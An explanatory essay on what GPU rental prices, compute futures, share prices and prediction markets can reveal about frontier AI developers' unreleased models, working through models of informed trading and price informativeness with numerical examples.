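# What chip prices, cloud spending and other market signals reveal about private AI progress

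## What developers know first, and how it could reach a market

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies, usually called frontier developers, train the world's most capable AI models. They finish training a model weeks or months before they sell it, and in the meantime they test it and often use it in their own research. Private progress is capability that a frontier developer has reached, or good evidence of that capability, that is not yet public.

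AI developers rent and buy huge numbers of chips, borrow money, sign electricity contracts and employ thousands of people who have savings to invest. These activities can affect market prices, many of which are public. A chip rental rate or a share price might therefore reflect what a developer has privately learned, much as a mining company's shares sometimes rise in the weeks before it announces a discovery. How much outsiders can infer from these prices depends first on what developers know and when they know it.

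### From training to release

Almost everything a developer does with a model uses compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The industry usually measures it in chip-hours. Most compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images but suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia is the main seller, and its A100, H100, H200 and B200 are successive products.

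Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers until its output improves. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this stage produces most of a model's intelligence and that later techniques mostly harness it. One of those techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it passes a test. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A developer can use the same GPUs for training or inference, so someone who sees a company buy chips can't tell from the purchase which use it plans.

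Developers learn what a new model can do while they are still building it. Staff can watch its prediction errors fall during pretraining, then give it standard tests, then try it on their own work. By that point a few hundred people may have good evidence of its abilities, though the model is still far from being a product. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, lists the remaining work: engineers have to make the model refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve it on the tasks customers care about. That takes weeks at least. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

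Meanwhile, the developer may already be using the model internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a wider definition that includes any model used for sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, even if customers can use it too. The narrow definition fits private progress better, because outsiders can test a model that is on sale. But they still cannot see how much that model speeds up its developer's research, which is a reason to keep the wider definition in mind.

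Besides being convenient, internal deployment can give a company a competitive advantage. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers these companies have, and Stix and colleagues argue that the first company to automate their work can use its lead to get further ahead. That company would have little reason to sell the same tool to its rivals, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) also argues.

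The developer then decides whether to release the model or keep it internal. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. They also described an argument among staff over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders cannot check these anonymous accounts, though an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If the accounts are right, public models can fall behind internal ones for reasons unrelated to how fast capability is growing.

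Anthropic is a current example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October 2026 examining the company's internal data, including test results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a similar figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's is higher because it counts the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative,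 to avoid helping other developers go faster.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that the information he would get from a job at a frontier developer would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He is not very sure of this estimate, which covers safety information as well as capabilities, and he is a well-connected researcher who already hears a good deal of gossip. The America First Policy Institute puts the lead of undisclosed models at about two months in early 2026, but doesn't explain how it got the figure. Buck notes that some past models stayed secret for much longer, and he expects the lead to grow again if one company gets far ahead of its competitors and no longer feels pressure to release its models.

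Companies publish their accounts every quarter, and two months is shorter than that, so a signal that first appears in the accounts may well arrive after the model has gone on sale. A signal in daily prices has a better chance of appearing before then.

### Who wants to know

When a company sells a model, its users, academic researchers, journalists and competitors soon produce information about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal deployment produces no such information, so regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the companies and that policymakers struggle to gauge its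 pace.

Governments want this knowledge mainly for defence. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software could help an attacker, and an agency that knew of it early could repair its own networks first. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets US agencies test powerful models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and its testing provisions apply to models that a developer plans to deploy externally. The America First Policy Institute wants to extend it to undisclosed models. One option it suggests is a monthly report to the government that would include benchmark scores and the amount of computing power used internally.

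Researchers would use the same facts to forecast, and to decide which safety problems to work on while there is time. Charnock and colleagues single out the share of a developer's internal inference that goes to its internally deployed models. Outsiders who knew this share could better predict those models' capabilities, and a shift of chips and staff towards internal use would be a sign that AI research is being handed over to AI. They also note that if a developer published it, rivals would learn something about its strategy and might feel compelled to speed up. In November 2026, OpenAI published internal measurements of its pretraining progress even though, as Pachocki acknowledges, they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

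Investors have money at stake in AI progress. A bank that lends against H100 chips needs to know whether anyone will want them in three years. A shareholder in a developer, or in one of its suppliers, would like to know about the next model before it is released. Unlike a government or a researcher, an investor gains from this knowledge only by trading on it before other people have it, and that trading moves prices.

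### Three routes from a secret to a price

A developer's private knowledge reaches the market most directly when the developer acts on it. Suppose tests show that a new model can do useful research with little supervision. Its developer may want to run thousands of copies at once, which would take more GPUs than it has. It can rent them from a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or from a neocloud, a smaller cloud company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. If chips are scarce, the extra order raises rental prices for everyone else, even if nothing has leaked and nobody outside the company understands why the order came.

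Private progress may not lead to new chip orders. A developer with a large long-term contract can move chips from serving customers to internal work without ordering more. Progress may not need an unusual number of chips either. METR was confident that the acceleration it found at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% came from the use of AI in research. An outsider who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have seen no matching acceleration. Using more AI in research does require more inference, which may leave some trace, but it would be mixed in with the inference Anthropic runs for paying customers.

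Private knowledge can also reach a price when people who have it trade. An engineer who has seen the test results might buy shares in a chip supplier, or bet in a prediction market (a market in contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs) that her employer will release a model by June. Economists call her an informed trader, someone who trades on knowledge that the market as a whole lacks. Bankers, lawyers, contractors and the cloud salesman who took the order may also be informed traders. US law forbids employees to trade their own company's shares on important unpublished information, which deters some of them and gives the rest a reason to trade quietly and in small amounts. How far informed traders' buying moves the price depends on how much other trading hides it. Economists calculate this effect exactly in formal models of prices.

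Outsiders can also pay for information and trade on it. A hedge fund might buy satellite photographs of a data centre under construction, read applications for power connections, or interview former employees. It will spend the money only if it expects to learn something that prices do not yet reflect. This is plausible because information leaks from developers. Buck, for example, says he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. But much of the evidence a fund can buy, such as photographs of a building or a permit listing its megawatts, exists only after the developer has acted.

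### One price rise, three explanations

If the rent for an H100 goes up by 40% over two months, the reason may be that a coding assistant released in the spring has become popular and its developer needs more chips to serve customers. This is demand for a released model, in a product that anyone with a subscription can see.

Demand for chips may also rise because people's expectations have changed, even if usage has not. Cloud companies and start-ups read a confident forecast, conclude that chips will be scarce next year, and reserve capacity now. They may be right, but their orders reflect beliefs about AI's future that anybody can form from public information.

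The remaining possibility is private progress, in which a developer is renting chips to run a model the public has not heard of. The H100 rental price is the same in all three cases.

The three are harder to separate because they are connected. Private progress turns into demand for released models once the developer puts the new model on sale. Insiders' public remarks influence everyone's beliefs, whether or not the insiders have seen anything new. But a developer that keeps its best model inside for safety reasons has private progress without sales from it. On the day Mills's article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Nothing shows that the article caused the fall, but a fall would be a sensible response to learning that a company's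 strongest models may be too dangerous to sell. It is therefore debatable whether private progress should raise or lower a share price.

### How far a price rise should change an observer's mind

The standard tool here is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The numbers that follow are made up to show the arithmetic.

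An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that some developer has made a large private advance in the last few months. If one has, she gives a 40% rise in chip rents a probability of 0.7. If none has, she still gives it 0.5, because customers and optimists can push up rents without any help. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. Now the rise happens. Her new probability of an advance, known as the posterior, is

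(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.54 ≈ 26%.

In a hundred such periods, 20 would contain an advance, and rents would jump in 14 of them. Rents would also jump in 40 of the 80 periods without an advance, so 14 of the 54 jumps would accompany an advance. A dramatic jump in rents therefore raises the observer's estimate of the chance of an advance from 20% to about 26%, because jumps are nearly as common without an advance as with one. If rents had not jumped, her estimate would have fallen to about 13%.

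She would need a likelihood ratio of 4 to move from 20% to even odds, and she could get there by ruling out other explanations for the rise. Suppose she can check that no popular product came out, that chip deliveries arrived on time and that investors were no more excited than usual. If a 40% rise under those conditions has a probability of 0.1 without an advance and still 0.7 with one, the ratio is 7 and her posterior is 64%. Most of the work in reading a market signal is estimating how likely it would be if nothing secret had happened.

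Combining weak signals helps less than it seems to. Five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, would raise her estimate to about 57%. But chip rental prices, neocloud share prices and hyperscalers' construction plans are far from independent, because a single popular product can lift all of them in the same month.

At almost any time, some developer almost certainly has an unreleased model better than its public ones, and observers don't need market prices to know that. The 20% in the example refers to a *large* advance, one beyond the usual lead of a couple of months. Two observers who define "large" differently will start from different numbers.

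### The signals

The spot price of compute is the price of renting a chip now, without a long commitment, and it can change daily. Large developers get much of their compute through privately negotiated contracts that often run for four or five years, and outsiders rarely see the terms. A futures contract on compute is an exchange-traded agreement that pays according to the rental price on a later date, so its price reflects traders' expectations as well as today's rental price.

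The resale price of a used GPU reflects expectations further into the future, because a buyer has to judge what the chip will earn over the rest of its working life. A better successor lowers those expected earnings, and a shortage raises them. Capital spending, which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, involves far more money, but companies report it quarterly, and each total combines decisions that managers made at many different times.

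Share and bond prices respond within minutes to all kinds of news, so economists isolate one cause with an event study, which compares price movements around dated events with movements at other times. Prediction markets can measure expectations about AI progress more directly, since a contract can name a company, a capability and a deadline. But a contract pays out only when people can verify the event, so a trader who knows of a model that its developer will never announce can't collect a payout for being right.

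## How much of an insider's knowledge a price reveals

Suppose shares in a chip supplier trade at $100, and an engineer at a frontier developer has seen test results that make the shares worth $120. She profits on every share she buys for less than $120. If she and her colleagues have enough money, they will keep buying until the price reaches $120, and anyone who understands the market could then infer the test results from the price. Economists call such a price fully revealing. If all prices were fully revealing, outsiders could follow private AI progress by looking up a few share prices.

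### Why prices can't reveal everything

A hedge fund that wants to know how a developer's next model is coming along usually has to pay analysts and buy data. Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a fully revealing price would make this spending pointless, because the fund could get the same information from the price for free. Every fund would therefore stop paying. But then nobody would be trading on the information, so the price would no longer reflect it, and a fund that did pay could make a profit. A market with fully revealing prices therefore has no stable outcome, whether or not any funds pay for information.

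Noise solves this problem. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, anyone can observe one part of a risky asset's return by paying a cost c, but nobody can observe the other part. The asset's supply varies at random, and traders can't see it. When the price is high, those who haven't paid can't tell whether the informed traders have had good news or the supply is low. This lets the informed traders make some profit, and more people pay to become informed until the benefit just covers the cost.

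Grossman and Stiglitz calculate how much the price reveals at that point. They measure uncertainty by variance, the average squared error of the best available forecast. In equilibrium,

(variance for someone who sees only the price) / (variance for someone who paid) = e^(2ac),

where a is risk aversion, a measure of how much traders dislike uncertain profits. If a is 2 and the information costs 0.1 in the model's units of money, the ratio is e^0.4, or about 1.49. Someone who only watches the price therefore faces 49% more variance than someone who paid. If the cost falls to 0.01, the gap shrinks to 4%. Prices reveal more when information is cheap, though Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trading dwindles as this happens, since everyone ends up with nearly the same beliefs.

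The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. Extra noise hides informed trades better, which makes them more profitable, so more people pay for the information until the price is exactly as revealing as it was before. This happens only if the information is for sale. Any fund can pay for satellite photographs of a data centre, so the number of traders who use them can grow. But a fund can't simply buy a developer's unreleased test results, because the developer decides who sees them. For that kind of knowledge, it is more realistic to treat the number of informed traders as fixed, in which case the amount of noise strongly affects how much the price reveals.

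The engineer got her information free, so the problem of cost doesn't apply to her, but she still couldn't profit from it in a market without noise. This follows from what economists now call the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. Suppose everyone is rational and content with what they already own, and all of them know this about each other. If the engineer offers $105 for a share, the owner will conclude that she has learned it is worth more than that, because she has no other reason to want it, and he will refuse. He would refuse any other price she was willing to pay for the same reason.

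The engineer can trade only if some people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Economists call these people noise traders. A saver may need cash for a house, or an index fund may have new deposits to invest. If the $105 offer could easily have come from a noise trader, the owner will accept it, and the price will then reveal part of what the engineer knows.

### Many traders who each know a little

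Grossman and Stiglitz's informed traders all see the same fact. Diamond and Verrecchia, in *Information Aggregation in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy* (1981), and Martin Hellwig, in a 1980 paper, worked out what happens when each trader has separate, imperfect evidence. This is closer to what a developer's engineers, its bankers and the cloud salesman who took its order have. The two models differ mainly in the source of the noise. Diamond and Verrecchia's traders start with random holdings of the asset, and each knows only her own, so nobody knows the total supply.

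The lecture slides *Rational Expectations and Market Microstructure in Financial Markets* (Cespa and Vives, 2008) derive the result for a market in which only some traders have private evidence. Precision is 1 divided by variance, so more precision means less uncertainty. Before trading, everyone expects the asset's true value, v, to equal m, with precision h. A share L of the traders each receive a private signal s, which is v plus an independent error, with precision t. The others see only the price p. All traders have risk aversion a, and there are so many that no single one can move the price. The supply x is random and unobserved, with mean zero and precision n. All random quantities are normally distributed.

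Start by guessing that seeing the price is equivalent to seeing a noisy measurement of v, called z, whose precision q is still unknown. An informed trader then has three pieces of evidence, and her best forecast weights each by its precision:

forecast = (h m + q z + t s) / (h + q + t).

The variance of this forecast is 1 / (h + q + t). A trader with this kind of risk aversion buys an amount equal to (forecast − price) / (a × variance). Substituting the forecast and its variance gives

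demand = [h m + q z + t s − (h + q + t) p] / a.

Her private signal s affects her demand only through the term (t / a) s, so she buys t / a more units for each one-unit increase in s, whatever she has learned from the price.

Now add up everyone's demand. With so many informed traders, the errors in their signals cancel out and the average signal equals v. Their total demand therefore contains the term (L t / a) v. Everything else in it depends on the price and on facts that everyone knows, and so does the whole demand of the uninformed traders. Since total demand has to equal the supply x, anyone who sees the price can calculate (L t / a) v − x. She can't separate v from x, but she can divide by L t / a to get

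z = v − (a / (L t)) x.

This is the noisy measurement of v that the traders assumed, so the guess was correct. The noise in it has variance (a / (L t))² / n, which makes its precision

q = (L t / a)² × n.

Price informativeness is the share of an observer's uncertainty, measured as variance, that seeing the price removes. Suppose h = 1, t = 4, a = 2 and n = 1. If every trader is informed, q = (1 × 4 / 2)² × 1 = 4. Seeing the price raises the observer's precision from h = 1 to h + q = 5, so her variance falls from 1 to 0.2, a reduction of 80%. If only one trader in ten is informed, q = (0.1 × 4 / 2)² × 1 = 0.04, and her variance falls to 1 / 1.04, a reduction of about 4%.

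| Share of traders who are informed | Precision of the price (q) | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.04 | 4% |

The percentages fall so quickly because of the square. When v rises by one unit, the informed traders together want 2 more units of the asset if everyone is informed, but only 0.2 more if one in ten is. The random supply typically varies by about 1 unit either way. To an observer, an ordinary change in supply therefore looks like a change in the asset's value of 0.5 if everyone is informed and 5 if one in ten is. Her typical error is ten times larger in the second case, and since variance is the square of that error, the price is a hundred times less precise.

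This is discouraging for an observer looking for private progress. Very few people have seen a secret model's test results, and those who have may be cautious about trading on them. Caution has the same effect as a higher a, and doubling a reduces what the price reveals as much as halving the number of informed traders. When one trader in ten is informed, an observer who sees a price one standard deviation above what she expected should raise her estimate of v by only about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.9 when everyone is informed.

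Assuming that errors are independent can also overstate how much the price reveals. Colleagues at one developer may all have seen the same benchmark score, so a misleading benchmark would affect all of them. If the informed traders share a single signal with precision 4, the price removes 67% of the variance when everyone is informed, instead of 80%. When one in ten is informed, it still removes about 4%, because nearly all the error then comes from noise.

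### One insider who hides

All the traders in that derivation are too small to move the price, but an insider who is the only one to know something has to worry that her own buying will reveal it. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models such an insider, who knows v exactly and cares only about her expected profit. Noise traders place random orders. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of every trade, see only the total of her order and theirs, and set the price equal to their best estimate of v given that total.

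Suppose v is $100 on average with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The market makers raise the price by some amount λ for each share of net buying. If the insider orders y shares, she expects to pay 100 + λy for each of them, so her expected profit is

(v − 100 − λy) × y.

Her expected profit is largest when her order is y = (v − 100) / (2λ), half the order that would push the price all the way to v. If she bought more, she would lose more from the higher price on all her shares than she gained on the extra ones. The market makers anticipate this, and with these numbers they choose a λ of half a cent. If v is $110, she buys 1,000 shares and expects the price to rise to $105 and her profit to be $5,000.

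On average, this one round of trading removes half of the market's variance about v. The insider's order has the same standard deviation as the noise traders', 1,000 shares, so half the variance in total orders comes from her knowledge, and the price moves in proportion to total orders.

If the noise doubles, so that the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 2,000 shares, the market makers react half as much to each share. She therefore buys 2,000 shares when v is $110 and makes $10,000. She still expects the price to rise to $105. The price is exactly as informative as before because she uses the extra noise to hide a bigger trade.

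This differs from the case of many traders, where more noise (a lower n) makes the price less informative. Kyle's insider trades twice as much because she doesn't mind the extra risk. Kyle points out that the result disappears if she is risk averse. She also needs enough money for the trade, and an engineer with $50,000 in savings can't buy 2,000 shares at $100, or even 1,000. A real insider who acts alone would probably reveal less than half of what she knows in one round, and she would reveal less in a busy market than in a quiet one.

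An insider who can trade many times spreads out her purchases, because a large order today would raise the price she pays tomorrow. Kyle shows that when trading is continuous, her knowledge enters the price at a constant rate, and the price reflects all of it by the time the news becomes public. If that happens in 90 days, the market's uncertainty about the asset's value, measured as variance, has fallen by a third after 30 days and by two thirds after 60.

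During those 90 days, outsiders see no price trend that would reveal her presence. The market makers' price is always their best estimate, so on public information the next move is as likely to be down as up. The drift towards v becomes visible only once everyone knows what v was. A researcher can therefore find traces of an insider in old price charts, though nobody could have used them at the time.

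Kyle's insider also knows when her information will become public. A developer's staff often don't know when, or whether, their model will be released. In *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation*, the announcement comes at a random date, so the insider has no deadline for trading on what she knows and may never reveal all of it. Competition, however, should make the price move sooner, because if thirty colleagues know the same result, each has a reason to buy before the others do.

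### From shares to chips

People buy shares to make money from them, but companies usually rent GPUs to use them. Sockin and Xiong (2013), in *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets*, adapted the theory to inputs such as crude oil and copper. In their model, each manufacturer has some private evidence about how strong the world economy will be, but must decide how much copper to buy before finding out. Manufacturers' products are worth more when other manufacturers produce more, so each wants to know what the others expect. The copper price is a clue, because it rises when other buyers are optimistic, but it also rises when mines have trouble, which only the suppliers can see.

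A higher price normally makes buyers cut back. In Sockin and Xiong's model, a higher copper price also signals a stronger economy, which makes manufacturers want more copper. Under some conditions this second effect is larger, so manufacturers buy more copper when its price rises.

The same misunderstanding can make a supply problem look worse than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortage would raise the price by 10% if everyone knew the cause. Buyers who don't know it might attribute 30% of any rise to strong demand and bid that much more, which adds another 3 percentage points. They treat that rise the same way, which adds 0.9 points, and so on. The total is 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14%, even though every buyer is behaving sensibly given what he can see.

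Most of this carries over to compute. The unknown v becomes the value of an extra hour of GPU time, which depends partly on what the best models can do. Frontier developers have private evidence about that from their own tests, while smaller renters may watch rental prices for hints. The hidden supply problem could be a late shipment of chips or a data centre still waiting for its grid connection. If a late shipment pushes up H100 rents, a start-up may wrongly conclude that the big developers have made progress, and reserve extra capacity. That added demand raises rents further, so the price an observer sees is high partly because other renters reacted to the earlier rise.

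The letters in the formula also have rough counterparts. L is the share of visible demand that comes from buyers with private knowledge, and t is the quality of their test results. Risk aversion, a, corresponds to a developer's reluctance to commit money to chips based on early tests. Noise includes changes in supply and growth in demand for models already on sale.

The compute market fits the model poorly in several ways. It has only a few well-informed buyers, so their errors may not average out. If a developer's internal tests overstate its new AI model's abilities, its order for chips will raise rents as much as an order based on sound tests.

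These buyers also get much of their compute through private contracts. When a developer takes 50,000 GPUs off the market this way, other renters see only that fewer GPUs are available. If a secret result prompted the order, outsiders can't tell the resulting shortage on the spot market from one caused by a late shipment.

A developer is big enough to move the price by itself, so it has some of the same incentives as Kyle's insider and may split a large order among several cloud companies or buy slowly. But Kyle's figure of one half does not apply here, because it depends on market makers who see all the orders together and set the price at their best estimate of v. Each cloud company sees only its own customers' orders. A developer racing its competitors may also be in too much of a hurry to hide its demand.

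Nobody can store GPU time. A trader who knows that a share will be valuable next year can buy it now and keep it, which raises today's price, but she can't rent a thousand GPU-hours today and use them next year. Knowledge about next year's demand therefore has little effect on today's spot price unless it changes how much compute somebody wants today. To trade on what she knows, she would need a longer rental agreement or a futures contract.

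Sockin and Xiong also add a futures market to their model. The futures price gives manufacturers information that the spot price doesn't, because futures trade at a different time and their noise comes from a different source, financial traders who take positions for reasons unrelated to copper. Manufacturers can't separate that noise from real news, so it affects how much copper they order and therefore the spot price.

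Normal inventories don't rule out speculation as the cause of a high commodity price. The usual test assumes that if speculators push the price of copper too high, manufacturers will use less and unsold copper will pile up in warehouses. Sockin and Xiong show that manufacturers may instead misread the high price as a sign of a strong economy and use more copper, so inventories needn't rise. For the same reason, a lack of idle GPUs would not rule out speculation in compute.

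### When a government acts on the price

A government might want to use market prices to decide which AI developer to investigate or restrict. Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, studied how such a policy would change those prices. They add a government to the model with many informed traders. The government sees a firm's share price, has some private information, and can raise or lower the firm's cash flow. A corrective government helps weak firms, perhaps at the expense of strong ones, as when it rescues a failing bank. An amplifying government does the opposite, for example by closing weak banks.

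Suppose a government helps firms that are doing badly. If it acts on its own information, it will probably notice and help when a firm is doing worse than its share price suggests. This makes the shares less risky, so traders take larger positions on what they know, and the price reveals more. If the government relies on the share price instead, it is responding to something traders can already see, so its response doesn't protect them against anything they are still unsure about. They trade more cautiously, and the price reveals less.

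The size of the effect depends on the values assumed. Suppose that in the earlier example, where everyone is informed, a government offsets half of its estimate of the firm's departure from normal. If the government's own information is as precise as one trader's signal, Bond and Goldstein's equations imply that the price removes about 82% of the variance. If the government has no information of its own and relies entirely on the price, the figure is 80%, which is a small loss.

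A corrective government can therefore do better by promising in advance not to rely too heavily on prices, even though it will later be tempted to use them fully. In the version published in 2015, Bond and Goldstein conclude that such a commitment is optimal in some cases. It also follows that a government's own information is worth more than it first appears. The monthly reports on undisclosed models that the America First Policy Institute has proposed would give officials some information directly, and might also make share prices more informative by reducing officials' dependence on them.

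This holds if the government intends to hold back whichever developer is furthest ahead. That policy is corrective in Bond and Goldstein's sense because it takes value from the strongest firm. If the government plans to give the leader large defence contracts instead, the policy is amplifying. Under an amplifying policy, a government that acts on its own information adds to the traders' risk, and it can make prices more informative by giving them more weight in its decisions. At present traders would have to guess which policy a government will choose.

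Publishing more does not always help. In the corrective case, if the government publishes what it knows about the firm, traders trade less on their own information because they have lost part of their advantage. They trade more if it explains its policy goals instead, because that removes a source of risk. Siemroth, an economist at the University of Essex, finds that policymakers whose goals strongly affect asset values should publish their information before trading begins, but that secrecy can be better in other cases.

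Watching more prices may not help either, since Bond and Goldstein show that giving the government more securities to learn from sometimes makes prices less informative overall. A government also can't easily fix the problem with a tax or subsidy. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) shows that traders may gather too much or too little private information, and may also trade on it too much or too little. In general, no policy based only on prices and the amounts that individuals trade can correct both problems.

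### When the traders use AI

AI is also changing how traders use information. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, November 2026) compares two investors. One visits a supplier and finds that orders are unexpectedly strong. The other uses a powerful AI model to find a subtle pattern in company reports that anyone can download. Both may make money and move the price, but only the investor who visited the supplier has added information that wasn't already public.

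Shimao finds that as AI gets better at analysing public records, investors respond less to their private evidence. If a model can already estimate a company's sales from its reports, the visit to the supplier changes the forecast by less. But a better forecast also reduces risk, which encourages bigger trades. In the earlier derivation these two effects cancel exactly, which is why the response to a private signal was t / a regardless of what else the trader knew. They don't cancel if the asset's payoff also depends on something nobody can forecast. Better analysis then leaves much of the risk in place, so investors trade less on their private evidence.

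In a numerical example, the precision of the new private information in prices falls from 2.47 before the advanced AI arrives to 2.26 when investors first use it. After investors retrain their algorithms on the changed market, it falls to 2.07, about 16% below where it started. Much of the extra loss in one example comes from investors who never bought the better AI but retrained their old algorithms on prices that other people's AI had changed.

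The same trades can make prices more useful to people who are not good at analysing public records, because the price now contains conclusions they couldn't have reached themselves. Shimao simulated markets in which neural networks learned to trade, and tested how much the price helped outside observers forecast dividends. As more traders adopted the stronger AI, the price became 12.4% more helpful to an observer with limited tools and 6.8% less helpful to one with advanced tools. The benefit of upgrading from weak to strong AI fell by 44%. This is Grossman and Stiglitz's argument applied to computing power, since traders have less reason to pay for an analysis when the price already contains much of it.

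Shimao's evidence from outside the simulations is more limited. In 58,807 quarterly observations of US companies, adding current market data such as the share price reduced a simple model's earnings forecast errors by 0.60%, but a richer model's by only 0.14%. Shimao also gave two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same financial information and a hypothetical private estimate of a company's next earnings surprise. When the information included past share returns, the newer model adjusted its forecast about 6% less in response to the private estimate. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that AI trading has already made real prices less informative about secrets.

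AI traders would also make it harder to detect private progress from share prices. A fund could use a strong model to infer from building permits, job advertisements and published research that a developer is probably about to make an advance, and then buy shares in its suppliers. The share prices would rise before any announcement, just as they would if an engineer had traded on test results, even though nothing had leaked. An outsider who already uses similar tools on the same records would learn little from the rise, because she could have made the same guess.

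## Chip rental prices and compute futures

Chip rents can reveal private progress only if more capable models make chips more valuable to the people who rent them. In theory, they should. Suppose a model running on one H100 could do the work of a software engineer who costs an employer $250,000 a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that work is worth about $28.50 an hour. Companies would bid against each other for the chips until the hourly rent came close to that value.

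Actual rents are far lower. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, so rents would have to rise about tenfold. Some people who make the argument say fifteenfold, which would be right if an H100 rented for $1.90 an hour, but one-year contracts already cost $2.10 to $2.70 in April. But $250,000 may be too low a value for such a model. An engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so a chip running all the time at the engineer's pace would do the work of four people.

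If a developer secretly had a model this good, it could rent an H100 for $2.74 and get at least $28.50 of work from it. It would have a strong reason to rent every chip it could find, and rents would not stay near $3 for long. Low rents are therefore some evidence that no developer has such a model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a developer won't run its secret model on just anyone's chips and may not have enough useful work for a million extra engineers.

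### Where the extra value could go instead

A more capable model makes an hour of compute worth more to someone, but the owner of the chip doesn't necessarily collect the difference. The developer may keep it as profit. A developer's revenue depends on rents as follows:

revenue = C × s × p / (1 − m),

where C is the number of chip-hours it has, s is the share it uses to serve customers, p is the rent per chip-hour, and m is its margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers.

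If C triples in a year while s, p and the margin stay the same, revenue triples. If the margin also rises from 40% to 80%, 1 − m falls from 0.6 to 0.2, which triples revenue again. The developer now earns nine times as much, but rents haven't changed, so an outsider who watched only rents would miss the whole improvement.

A developer can't repeat this many times. Another year of ninefold growth would require a margin of 93%, and the year after that would require 98%. Customers would pay such a markup only if no competitor had a model nearly as good. The developer could increase s instead, but chips that serve customers aren't available for training the next model. If revenue keeps growing much faster than the supply of compute, p has to rise eventually, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

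Cheaper rival models limit the margin, but they also need chips, so they don't necessarily keep rents from rising. Many come from Chinese companies that let anyone download and run them. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists demand for two downloadable models, GLM and Kimi K2.5, among the causes of the shortage in early 2026. Competition would lower rents only if the rival models did the same work with fewer chip-hours and customers didn't respond by asking for more work.

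The value of the work may also fall. The first few thousand artificial engineers would replace expensive people, but ten million of them might have to do jobs that nobody had thought worth paying for. Economists usually answer that high-skilled immigration doesn't tend to lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce can specialise and invents more, but it is hard to know whether that holds if the new workers arrive within a year or two. Some industries also have bottlenecks that more thinking can't remove. For example, a drug that a model designs in an afternoon still has to be tested on patients in a clinical trial.

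Finally, high rents encourage people to build more chips. Supply has recently grown about threefold a year, with roughly 1.4 times coming from better chip technology, 1.2 times from new factories and 1.8 times from giving AI a larger share of the most advanced production. Growth from the larger share will run out first. If AI already takes about 60% of that production, taking all of it would multiply supply by only 1.67. Supply will probably respond more slowly over the next few years than it did over the last few, so the argument for higher rents is stronger than the same argument would be for copper or wheat prices.

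### Three ways to measure a rent

No exchange publishes the price of renting an H100 for an hour. Several companies estimate it using different methods, so two indices compiled in good faith can differ by a dollar.

The easiest way to track rental prices is to collect the prices that cloud companies advertise. This method covers many providers and can run every hour, but it may include prices that nobody pays. SemiAnalysis says that providers of on-demand GPUs, which customers can rent by the hour without a commitment, usually set a price and keep it for long periods, so when demand rises, more of their chips are in use before the price changes. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of chips in use a better early indicator of demand for these GPUs than the price.

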